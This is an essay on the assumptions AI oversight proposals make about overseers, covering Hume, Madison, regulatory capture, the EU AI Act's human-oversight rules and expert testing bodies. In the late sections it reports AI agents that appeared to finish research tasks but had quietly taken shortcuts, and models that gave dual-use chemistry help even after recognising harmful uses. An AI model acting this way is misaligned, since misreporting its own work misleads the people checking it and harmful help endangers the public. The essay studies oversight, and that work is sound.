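# What AI oversight proposals assume about human nature

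## What oversight proposals assume about overseers

AI oversight means having someone check AI systems, and the people who build and use them, with the power to warn, correct or stop them. Proposals differ on who this should be. Some give a human operator the power to override the system. Others rely on professional auditors, government agencies, panels of citizens, investors, or the staff and directors of the AI companies themselves. Each proposal works only if these people behave roughly as its designer expects, but designers often don't state what they expect. People were asking what to expect from those who hold power long before AI, and most of the useful vocabulary comes from constitutional theory and economics.

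Suppose a frontier developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, has trained a new model. The model was harmless in nearly all tests, but in a handful of runs it gave a tester with no training in biology usable help with a dangerous pathogen. The company's scientists disagree about whether those runs were flukes. More tests would take three months, and a competitor is about to launch a similar model. Should the company release its model?

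The test results do not settle the matter, so the decision depends heavily on who makes it. A chief executive will probably say yes unless they are willing to give up a quarter's revenue over a few odd test runs. The head of safety may say no, but may also own shares worth several million dollars. A government inspector owns no shares, but might not understand the tests and may hope to work for the company in two years' time. A panel of citizens would share the risk with everybody else, but would have to rely on somebody's summary of the evidence. The answer can change if the decision moves to a different role, or if a different person fills the same role.

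### Three ways to fail

Anyone who entrusts a decision to an overseer may be making three assumptions, any one of which can be false while the other two are true. The competence assumption is that overseers can notice and correctly judge what they are there to catch. The good-motives assumption is that they want to protect the public when they take up the role. The incorruptibility assumption is that they keep acting from good motives even when money, career, loyalty or power gives them a reason not to.

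An honest evaluator who cares about the public, has no stake in the company and reads every page of the test report can still approve a dangerous model. This can happen if the tests consisted of single questions and the danger appears only when the model works on a problem for several days. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, treat the ability to detect failures as the fundamental requirement of oversight. They add that further review can help when reviewers miss a failure because people are fallible, but that further review by similar people does not help when the reviewers lack the understanding to recognise that kind of failure.

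An able but indifferent official fails differently. The official sees at once what the odd runs mean and records them accurately in an appendix, but recommends nothing, to avoid the meetings that would follow. No offer has corrupted this official, who never wanted to protect the public in the first place.

A well-meaning auditor can also be compromised by money. For example, an auditor who took the job to prevent harm and understands the results perfectly well may work for a firm that gets 60% of its income from the developer, under a contract that is up for renewal in the spring. In the second draft, the auditor changes "serious danger" to "residual concern". This can happen without a bribe, and without the auditor ever deciding to mislead anyone.

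These cases look the same from outside because the model is released with an overseer's approval in each, but they need different remedies. The evaluator who could not see the problem needs better tests and training, and higher pay would not help. The indifferent official should not have been hired. The auditor was a good hire but needs a different source of income.

### Hume's knave

In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), David Hume endorsed a maxim he attributed to political writers, now known as the knave principle. Under this principle, people designing a government should assume that every man is a knave who acts only from private interest, and should arrange the government so that this interest leads him to serve the public. Otherwise, Hume argued, citizens can rely only on their rulers' goodwill, which he considered no security at all.

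Hume did not think that everyone is a knave. He found it "somewhat strange" that a maxim should be true in politics and false in fact, and he explained this by how people behave in groups. People are more honest in private life than in public life, Hume thought, and will go further for their party than for themselves. Honour, the wish for other people's good opinion, usually restrains them. But a member of a large body can get that good opinion from colleagues by serving the body's common interest, and soon learns to ignore the complaints of outsiders. Voting makes this worse, because if self-interest sways only the majority, the whole assembly acts as though none of its members had any regard for the public.

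Both points apply fairly easily to the release decision. If four of the seven members of a company's internal committee have large shareholdings and vote for their own financial interest, the scruples of the other three don't affect the outcome. The four may not feel like knaves either, because the colleagues they spend time with all think the launch is a good idea.

Hume's essay gave the knave principle its classic form, but the arrangement it describes depends partly on members of parliament who are not knaves. He argued that the House of Commons had the formal power to take over the entire British state, because it alone granted money and the royal veto had become little more than a formality. It held back because the crown had many offices to give away and most members stood to lose from a takeover. Opponents called this influence corruption. Hume condemned private bribery, but he thought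 some degree of this dependence was inseparable from a mixed constitution. He also said that the crown prevailed with the help of "the honest and disinterested part of the house".

### Madison's two strategies

Alexander Hamilton took the maxim from Hume's essay, but the fullest American version of the idea is in the *Federalist* papers, the newspaper essays that defended the proposed US constitution. In *The Federalist 51* (February 1788), James Madison asked how to stop one branch of government from absorbing the others. He thought written limits were inadequate. Each branch needs "a will of its own", so its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, and should not depend on them for their pay. Without independence in pay, Madison added, independence in everything else would be "merely nominal". Each branch also needs the legal means to resist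 the others, and its members need a personal motive to use those means, so "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". He described this policy as using rival interests to make up for "the defect of better motives".

Two other details in the essay bear on AI. Madison relaxed his rule on appointments for judges. Their work requires special qualifications, so he thought they should be appointed by whatever method best secures those qualifications, and permanent tenure would soon destroy any sense of dependence on whoever appointed them. This is the one point where the essay considers competence rather than motives. Madison was also wary of giving the executive an absolute veto, because the holder might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. A power to halt the release of an AI model is much the same kind of veto.

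Thirteen days later, in *The Federalist 57*, Madison began instead with the qualities rulers should have. A constitution should aim first to obtain rulers with the "most wisdom to discern, and most virtue to pursue" the common good, and next to take precautions "for keeping them virtuous" while they hold office. That sentence contains all three assumptions, since wisdom is competence, virtue at the start is good motives, and virtue that lasts is incorruptibility. Madison then listed five things that would hold members of the House of Representatives to their duty. Voters have chosen them, presumably for qualities that merit the choice. They will feel some gratitude. Their vanity attaches them to a system that honours them. Frequent elections remind them that their power will end. And they and their friends must live under the laws they make. Madison granted that all this might still be insufficient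 to control "the caprice and wickedness of man".

The two essays describe two strategies, selecting good people and constraining whoever gets the job, and Madison wanted both. They can fail for different reasons. Selection depends on someone who can recognise wisdom and virtue from the outside, so it moves the competence assumption from the overseer to whoever chooses the overseer. Constraint depends on interests that really do conflict, and on rivals who can see what there is to object to. This second condition gets little attention in *The Federalist 51*, perhaps because one branch of government can usually tell when another is encroaching on it. With AI the condition is a demanding one. If neither the company, nor its competitor, nor the regulator understands what the odd test runs mean, all the ambition in the world will not produce an objection. (Whether designing for knaves also drives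 away the honest people whom selection is looking for is a separate dispute.)

### The same motives on both sides

Public choice, the economic study of politics, turned Hume and Madison's suspicion into a method. In *Public Choice*, James Buchanan (2003), one of its founders, recalled his annoyance that mid-twentieth-century economists catalogued the ways real markets fell short of an ideal, then presumed that government would correct the faults perfectly. He instead assumed that people have the same motives in politics as in markets, since they do not turn into "economic eunuchs" when they move from business into public life. In *Behavioral symmetry*, Tilley, Brennan and Munger (2025) still describe this assumption as one of the pillars of the field.

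Geoffrey Brennan and Buchanan made the argument for symmetry in *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, a chapter of their book *The Reason of Rules*. If an analyst compares a market with a government agency, and assumes that people are selfish in the market but public-spirited in the agency, the agency will look better. Nobody can then tell whether the institution or the people made the difference. If people do behave better in agencies, the analyst has to explain which of the agency's rules cause it.

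The two economists said that they assumed self-interest for a particular purpose, and they gave the example of someone, A, who wants a house built and must pay a large sum in advance. A asks about the reputations of several builders and picks B, whom A believes to be honest. A's lawyer then writes the contract as if B were a rogue, because the contract is there to protect A in case B is one. This is no insult to B, and A can still believe that B is honest. A has used both of Madison's strategies, first selecting B by reputation and then constraining B by contract.

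People arguing about AI can easily break the symmetry rule. "The companies are chasing profit, so a government agency should decide on releases" breaks it, unless the speaker explains what would keep the agency's officials from chasing budgets, promotions or later jobs in the industry. "Industry will capture the officials, so leave it to the founders, who care about safety" also breaks it, by trusting the founders' motives but not the officials'.

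Buchanan accepted that people in political roles may act to some degree on their view of the general interest, and that the economic model loses some of its predictive power there. Brennan and Buchanan admitted that a rule strict enough to stop a rogue will sometimes stop a far-sighted official too. A constitutional ban on budget deficits, in their example, might prevent a well-intentioned government from steadying the economy. They still preferred to design rules for people somewhat worse than average, because they thought rules fitted to average behaviour would be systematically too weak. The method does not specify how much worse than average to assume, so that has to be judged from facts about the particular group of overseers.

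### Stigler and capture

Symmetry gives a reason to expect self-interest in regulators, but it doesn't establish whose interests they will serve. George Stigler predicted in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, an industry acquires the regulation that governs it, and that the regulation works mainly for the industry's benefit. Economists now call this regulatory capture, in which a regulator is steered towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's.

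An industry can win a policy that harms the public because each company has much more at stake than each citizen. Stigler's leading example was the quota system that limited oil imports into the United States, which he estimated cost Americans $5 billion or more a year in higher prices. Divided among roughly 200 million people, that is about $25 each, too little to make it worth studying oil policy or organising a campaign. The quotas were worth billions to the oil companies, so they had strong reason to give politicians the votes and resources they need, including campaign contributions, fund-raising and work for a congressman's law firm. A legislator who refuses ten large industries will face ten well-funded efforts to elect somebody else, and most of the voters the legislator protected will not notice.

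None of this requires anyone to be wicked. Stigler thought it was pointless to criticise the American railway commission for favouring the railways, or to preach to its commissioners. He wrote that getting a different commission would require changing its political support and rewarding commissioners on some basis unrelated to their services to the carriers. In the terms used above, he was saying that the incorruptibility assumption fails because of the position, and that better people in the same position would also fail.

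It is less clear how often this happens. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, admire Stigler's essay but find its evidence thin. Stigler showed that in the early 1930s American states set tighter weight limits on trucks where railway hauls were short, and therefore where trucks competed most with trains. The railways' influence could explain this, but thinly populated states could also have had looser limits because they have both long hauls and empty roads, on which a heavy truck does less harm. Within a decade or so of the essay, the federal government had deregulated airlines and trucking, which is hard to explain if industries control their regulators. The consumer and environmental movements, meanwhile, won extensive new rules over the opposition of business. Carrigan and Coglianese also note the objection that officials may believe in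 their agency's mission. Stigler can fairly be read as identifying a constant pressure on regulators that other influences can outweigh.

The release decision fits the pattern he described. The gains from a launch go to one company and its investors, while the risk is spread across everyone. One difference is that a dangerous model might cost each person far more than $25. This larger potential loss does less to rouse the public than one might hope, because a citizen who spends a month studying pathogen tests still has only one vote. But the environmental movement shows that people with scattered losses do sometimes organise, particularly when they can see the harm.

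### Testing for ignorance as well

The suspicion so far has mostly been about people's motives. A later school, robust political economy, also considers their ignorance. *Liberalism, Socialism, and Robust Political Economy* summarises the programme as examining how an institution performs when the people in it are not assumed to be benevolent or omniscient. An Econlib introduction to public choice has a mnemonic for the same two concerns, saying that every system must "see with two I's", information and incentives.

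Designs should be tested under bad conditions because nearly any design looks fine under good ones. *Robust Political Economy and the Priority of Markets* argues the extreme case, that central planning would be as efficient as a free market given perfect information and rationality, and that an authoritarian state could be as just as a democracy given perfect compliance. Showing that an AI oversight scheme would succeed if its overseers were wise and good therefore proves very little, since nearly any scheme would.

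*Robust Institutions* (Farrant, 2004) argues, however, that institutions are only contingently robust, and that worst-case theorising is "best-case thinking in another guise". Every safeguard depends on trusting someone. A designer who stops trusting the company and brings in an auditor now has to trust the auditor, or a court, or the journalists who would expose the auditor. If every person in the system is both ignorant and corrupt, no arrangement of them will help. The test has a more modest practical use, which is to identify the people a design still has to trust, and for what.

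### Laux's two-by-two

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, applied this tradition to AI while the European Union's AI Act was still a draft. Article 14 of the draft called for effective human oversight of high-risk systems. Overseers were to understand a system's limits, be able to override or stop it, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Laux found that the draft required competence but gave little detail on how to achieve it.

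Laux's own scheme first classifies overseers by their place in the process. First-degree overseers can change the outcome of the decision itself, like a doctor who weighs a diagnosis suggested by software or a judge who has a computer's risk score for a defendant. Second-degree overseers, such as auditors and appeal bodies, can only correct decisions after they are made. Either kind may lack competence or have bad incentives, which gives four cells, filled here with examples close to his.

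| | First-degree: shapes the decision | Second-degree: reviews it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Lacks competence** | A doctor accepts the software's diagnosis on trust | A hospital's auditor lacks the statistics to detect biased treatment advice |
| **Has bad incentives** | A content moderator, bored and short of time, approves whatever the system suggests | An auditor goes easy on a developer to win the next contract |

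The grid is useful because a remedy for the problem in one cell can worsen the problem in another. For example, Laux observes that rotating auditors regularly makes them harder to capture but may leave them with less experience of the systems they check. Rotation falls under one of six design principles that he derives from democratic theory. The lower row covers more than greed, since it includes tired moderators as well as compromised auditors. It does not distinguish people who never cared from people whom the job wore down or corrupted. Making that distinction still requires treating good motives and incorruptibility as separate traits.

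Laux distinguished the two degrees of oversight with single outputs in mind, such as one diagnosis or one deleted post. When a whole model is released, the distinction becomes one of timing. A reviewer can often have a biased treatment recommendation reversed. But if a reviewer finds, a month after launch, that a model helps people make pathogens, they may be able to withdraw the model but can't undo the help it has already given. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, even withdrawal is impossible. Second-degree oversight comes too late for such harms, so preventing them depends almost entirely on the people who decide whether to release the model.

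### Four questions for any proposal

A reader can examine any oversight proposal by asking who oversees, what they must notice, why they would act, and what happens if they do not. Under a rule that an outside auditor must review each new model before launch, the auditor is the nominal overseer. If the company chooses the auditor, however, some of the oversight belongs to whoever makes that choice. The auditor must notice a few strange runs among thousands, and also which tests nobody thought to perform. Conscience, professional reputation or fear of a lawsuit might lead the auditor to act, but the fee is a reason not to.

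The last of the four questions is the easiest to forget, and the answer can depend on how a rule is worded. If the company may launch unless the auditor objects, then an auditor who misses the danger, doesn't care about it or wants the next contract can allow the launch by saying nothing. If the company needs the auditor's signature to launch, a compromised auditor has to sign a false statement, which some will refuse to do. The stricter rule doesn't help when an auditor signs in good faith on the basis of the wrong tests. It also lets a timid or spiteful auditor delay a harmless model for months, which is close to Madison's worry about an absolute veto.

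## Human-in-the-loop oversight: the attentive operator

Many proposals assign oversight to whoever already works with the AI system. In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a person must approve, or can override, what the system decides or does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital whose software reads head CT scans, highlights suspicious areas and scores the probability of a bleed. The hospital's radiologists could oversee the software before, during or after its work.

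If a radiologist must approve the software's reports beforehand, none reaches the ward until the radiologist has looked at the scan and signed. This is slow, and the hospital probably bought the software to save time. If the radiologist instead monitors the software and can override it, the software files its own reports while the radiologist watches and corrects any that look wrong. That is faster, but a distracted radiologist lets mistakes through by doing nothing.

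In a review after the event, a senior radiologist might check last month's reports and find a pattern that no single scan would show, such as missed bleeds in older patients. The hospital can then have the software retrained, but too late for last month's patients. Social media platforms in the EU rely partly on this kind of review. In *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto point out that a platform may let software remove a post but must involve qualified staff if the user complains.

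### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as in education, credit scoring, asylum or criminal proceedings. Others are products, or safety components of products, already covered by EU safety law. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), the European Commission has estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

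The final text, published as the European Commission's *Article 14*, places the main duty on the provider, the company that develops the system. It must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. "As appropriate and proportionate", the radiologists in the example must be able to understand what the software can and cannot do, notice when it behaves oddly, and interpret its scores correctly. They must be able to disregard, override or reverse any result, or decide not to use the software at all. They also need a stop button, or something similar, that halts it in a safe state. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, no earlier EU law explicitly mentioned a cognitive bias.

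A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. However, EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum authorities. A wrong match can lead these authorities to arrest or deport someone, so the exception removes the second check in some of the cases where it matters most. Having two overseers also doesn't guarantee a second check. In an example of AI in hiring, Gaube and colleagues found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other.

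None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since July, postponed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under EU safety law. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private bank that installs a credit-scoring system in November 2027 could therefore still be using it in 2035 without having to meet Article 14.

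### Article 22 of the GDPR

An older rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with safeguards, or made with the person's consent. Article 14 of the AI Act, by contrast, sets requirements for how companies build a system.

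A bank might try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by paying an employee to click "approve" on every automated refusal. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that, under the ruling, a decision can count as automated if it rests decisively on the automated score, even when an employee could overrule it. They conclude that a company could meet all the AI Act's oversight requirements and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. But an outsider will find it almost impossible to prove whether the employee really decided. The rules on data may also change. Freshfields, a law firm, expects agreement on a separate package of EU data and cybersecurity reforms in the first half of 2027.

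### The case for the operator

Supporters of human-in-the-loop oversight can argue that people have information the machine lacks, without claiming that people make fewer mistakes. A radiologist may have heard that the patient fell downstairs this morning, or that the scanner has been blurring images since Tuesday.

A person can also answer for the decision. The patient's family can ask the radiologist why the hospital sent the patient home, and a court or professional body can impose a penalty if the answer is bad, whereas nobody can discipline the software. The argument from dignity is separate and holds even if the software is always right. On this view, someone whose asylum claim fails is owed a decision by a person who can understand what the refusal means for them.

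Caseworkers might also refuse orders, as soldiers and officials sometimes have. If a minister wants to reject every applicant from a particular region, a scoring program will apply the new rule overnight.

Laux and Ruschemeier think a similar preference may explain why the AI Act mentions automation bias but not the opposite fault, people's tendency to distrust algorithms even when they are more accurate. Legislators may have preferred people who wrongly reject a machine's advice to people who wrongly follow it. If so, the legislators accepted some human error to preserve human autonomy.

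The idea also has political support. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI during its G20 presidency in 2027. The first of its four guardrails is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others are openness about risks, checks by independent experts, and AI that serves the public good.

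*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) publishes the transcript of Burnham speaking to a committee of MPs. He asks for control "at every level", which would include the operator's. But he also quotes a letter from the government's AI Security Institute, which believed, with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. If the institute is right, people might keep the formal power to step in without being able to tell when to use it. It also matters which humans have control. Burnham wants elected governments to shape AI's future, and letting an operator such as a radiologist stop a system does little to bring that about.

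### The overseer this requires

The operator in all these arguments is alert and well trained, has enough time and authority, and can say no without suffering for it. Most of these conditions depend on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The table compares what the operator needs with what the two articles contain.

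| What the operator needs | What Articles 14 and 26 require | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Controls to override and stop the system, and authority from the deployer | How managers react when someone uses it |
| Training | "Necessary" competence and training | How much is necessary, and how to test it |
| Alertness | Enabling operators to stay aware of automation bias | Workload, breaks and monotony |
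| Time | "Necessary support" | Minutes per case |
| Safety in saying no | Nothing specific | Targets, appraisals and promotion |

Authority is the best protected, partly because an inspector can see whether a system has a stop button. Training is less well protected. The 2026 amendment also relaxed a separate duty on all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understand AI. They must now support staff in developing that understanding, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

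The operator's time to review recommendations and safety in rejecting them get the least protection, and Article 26 expressly preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. Suppose a benefits office gives a caseworker 300 automated recommendations to check in an eight-hour day, which leaves 96 seconds for each, without breaks. Accepting a recommendation takes one click, while rejecting it takes a written explanation and perhaps a conversation with a manager who has a target to meet. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. These pressures strain the assumption that operators are incorruptible, even though nobody has bribed this caseworker, who may have taken the job to help people.

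### Why awareness is hard to enforce

The law requires an alertness that a court can hardly observe. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a notification requirement, met by a line in the manual or an on-screen warning not to rely too much on the system. They argue that this is not enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. Somebody would therefore have to show that the warning worked.

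It is difficult to show in a single case that an operator trusted the software too much. A radiologist who agrees with the software's wrong reading may have done so, or may have studied the scan carefully and made the same mistake. Psychologists usually need many decisions to establish a bias, and re-running a workplace's decisions as an experiment would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier think the most practical evidence would come from experts who examine the working conditions and the records. Time stamps, for example, might show that somebody approved forty scans in four minutes.

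Sometimes nobody can establish what the unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of hiring software whose provider treats results as fair if women's selection rate is at least 80% of men's. Ten women and ten men apply, and the software picks three women and four men. The result fails the test because the women's rate is only 75% of the men's, though one more woman would have made the numbers equal. An overseer who accepts the shortlist may have deferred to the software, or may have had good reasons to judge the shortlist fair. EU discrimination law relies less on fixed statistical thresholds than on context, so it may not settle whether the shortlist was fair.

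Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, but tiredness and workload also cause that bias, and the deployer controls those. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty, and that the technical standards still being prepared should refer to the latest research on how people work with AI.

Some systems are exempt from these duties on the assumption that human review works. A provider can decide for itself that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, for instance because the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". No authority has to check this decision before launch. If the reviewers defer to the system, it is exempt because of a safeguard that does not exist.

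### Taking the blame

If a radiologist with 90 seconds per scan misses a bleed that the software also missed, the hospital and the software company can both blame the radiologist, who signed the report. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and an operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. Human oversight may therefore hold the wrong person accountable, which undermines one of the best arguments for it, that somebody answers for the decision.

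Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, apply the term to people who use AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks in many steps. When OpenAI launched an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", because they could interrupt at any time. Passi and Singh argue that a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to pause it. They did fieldwork at a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on routine research tasks. Some agents appeared to have finished a task, but closer review showed that they had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. Specialists found these problems by examining outputs and logs afterwards, which an ordinary user with a deadline would be less likely to do. Better agents may not solve the problem, since users check less carefully when a system is nearly always right.

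### Designing a better role

Defenders of human oversight can accept most of this and answer that it describes badly designed jobs. Gaube and colleagues break the job into parts that an organisation can check. It can check whether overseers have the right information, notice what matters in it, interpret it correctly, and are able and willing to intervene. It can also check whether any intervention would work in the time available. Gaube and colleagues also spread the work, so that a radiologist corrects single reports, developers look for trends over months, and a compliance officer can demand retraining. Passi and Singh would similarly divide responsibility between builders, who would make an agent's work easier to inspect and constrain in advance, and deployers, who would assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to do it.

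Gaube and colleagues turned their scheme into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Using the template helped to clarify who was responsible for what, and exposed the problem with the two hiring overseers. This is evidence that the template helps people plan oversight, but the exercise did not measure whether overseers then caught more errors. Gaube and colleagues also acknowledge that real-time oversight may be infeasible where many AI agents interact.

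Testing the overseers would give better evidence. A hospital could mix 50 scans the software is known to have misread into the normal workload and count how many its radiologists correct. It could repeat the test at the end of a night shift, and include some scans the software read correctly to see whether the radiologists had started to reject good advice. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that empirical tests of each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but doubt that European legislators or standards bodies will want to impose the cost on every high-risk system. A hospital also has a reason not to volunteer. If its radiologists catch only 20 of the 50 errors, it may have to give them more time for each scan and lose much of the saving it bought the software for.

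## Expert bodies: the competent and impartial professional

Other proposals give oversight to specialists who neither built the AI system nor use it. In the release example, a virologist at a government institute could probably judge better than most people whether the odd test runs were flukes, and would gain nothing from an early launch. Some expert bodies only give advice, some test models, and some can decide whether a model is released. This difference in authority matters most when the experts think a developer is about to make a mistake.

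### Advising, testing and deciding

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments. Each year they summarise existing research for governments in reports meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The panel has no right to examine a company's unreleased model.

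The main testing body in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the AI Safety Institute, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that it recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Most proposals still call it CAISI. Its official duties, listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, include making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluating capabilities that could threaten national security, such as help with chemical weapons, but not approving releases.

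In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), the developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can then see what a model could do for someone who had bypassed its safeguards.

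The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, also tests models only with the developers' consent. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. A US official gave the reason for the request as "they're American companies", which is unrelated to how well the institute tests models.

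Non-profit evaluators such as METR also depend on developers' consent. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, describes how its members use outside assessors. The developers choose when to bring assessors in and how deeply they may investigate.

The US has no licensing agency to decide whether an AI model can be released, but *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would give a new regulator in the Commerce Department power to block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model is released. A draft of another, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary stop a release.

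| Body | If the developer refuses access | If the experts think a release is too dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| UN panel | It works from published research | It can warn governments, in general terms |
| METR and similar non-profits | They cannot test the unreleased model | They can tell the developer, and publish if their agreement allows |
| CAISI and the UK institute | They cannot test the unreleased model | They can tell the developer and their own government |
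| Licensing agency | It can refuse a licence | It can refuse a licence |

American officials have already made some of these decisions without a licensing law. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Later that month the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with customers approved one at a time (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). The Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls the result "a de facto licensing regime" and points out that an executive order of 2 June expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing.

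It is hard to tell what part experts played in these decisions, which may have rested on excellent technical advice or on very little. Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026) records a request to the Commerce Department for its legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria. In Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), senators later asked which agencies and officials made such decisions and what CAISI's role was. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House still hadn't published it.

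### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) proposes a federal law that would require more than voluntary testing but less than licensing. The law would give CAISI a permanent legal basis, more money, access to classified computers and the freedom to hire quickly at competitive pay. Once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. CAISI would assess each model's capabilities, safeguards and remaining risk, and recommend changes.

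CAISI could not approve or block the release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded to them. Congress would set a deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed it, even because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model "without penalty".

Suppose the deadline is 60 days and the model is the one that occasionally helped a novice with a pathogen. On day 50, CAISI's virologists conclude that the danger is real and recommend three more months of work on the safeguards. The company publishes their conclusion, adds that some of its own scientists disagree, and launches the next day. If the virologists are instead busy with a competitor's model until day 60, the company can launch on day 61 with no findings to publish.

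OpenAI gives several reasons for this design. It thinks democratic governments should set the rules, and that the US government has things no company can replicate, including classified intelligence and expertise in biological and chemical defence. But it also wants to protect iterative deployment, in which developers release successive versions of a model and learn from their use. It would rather have several sources of expertise than "a single institutional gatekeeper", and wants CAISI to take on new duties only as it gains the resources for them. A young agency with a veto could hold up a useful medical model for months because it had too few testers.

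Khan (2026) examined the blueprint provision by provision in a markup, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Khan concludes that "mandatory" here becomes closer to "advisory". An evaluator that can't withhold permission works much like a government red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, except that the company must disclose the results. Khan thinks this is workable for most of the framework, since developers would worry about their reputations and later lawsuits. The arrangement is weakest for catastrophes, because neither bad publicity nor a lawsuit can undo an engineered epidemic.

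Publicity might have a fair amount of influence. Hospitals and banks could hesitate to buy a model that government scientists had called dangerous, and injured people could cite the warning in court. OpenAI wants developers to remain liable for severe harms, but doesn't specify the legal standard. It also wants to ban federal agencies from using frontier models that haven't undergone a recognised safety evaluation. As worded, that ban wouldn't cover a model that was evaluated and did badly.

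The deadline causes a different problem by making the rule weakest when CAISI is busiest. Several companies launching in the same month could overload it without intending to. Khan suggests that a missed deadline should lead to a limited extension instead of automatic permission. More money would also help, although Khan expects the main shortage to be of experts, whom industry can pay more, rather than of computers. A draft House bill implied funding of about $100 million a year.

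CAISI would also develop some of its test methods with the companies it tests. OpenAI gives priority to measuring recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Developers would supply their own data and help design the measurements, along with academics, security agencies and international partners. Khan accepts that some industry input is unavoidable because much of the expertise is inside the companies. But whoever defines the benchmark also decides what counts as dangerous, so a neutral law could end up enforcing the industry's own standard. Khan proposes that CAISI publish its methods, have independent experts validate them, and keep the final say over what they contain.

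The order in which Congress took these steps would also matter. OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. Congress could override those laws in a day, but Khan expects the new test methods to take years. In the meantime, California's existing safety law might no longer apply and CAISI might not yet be able to do its job. Eight days after OpenAI published its blueprint, Anthropic proposed a rival framework in which the government could block a release.

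### The case for experts

Whether a model gives dangerous help is partly a factual question that most people can't answer. As part of their partnership, CAISI and Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, worked on a chemistry benchmark called DualChem. Experts chose 600 realistic questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and evaluators with PhD-level knowledge reviewed them. Scale then tested about 30 frontier models. According to FedScoop, the models were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%.

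More worryingly, the models usually answered even when they had identified possible harmful uses of a question, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. Someone without training in chemistry would probably not have noticed this from reading a few answers.

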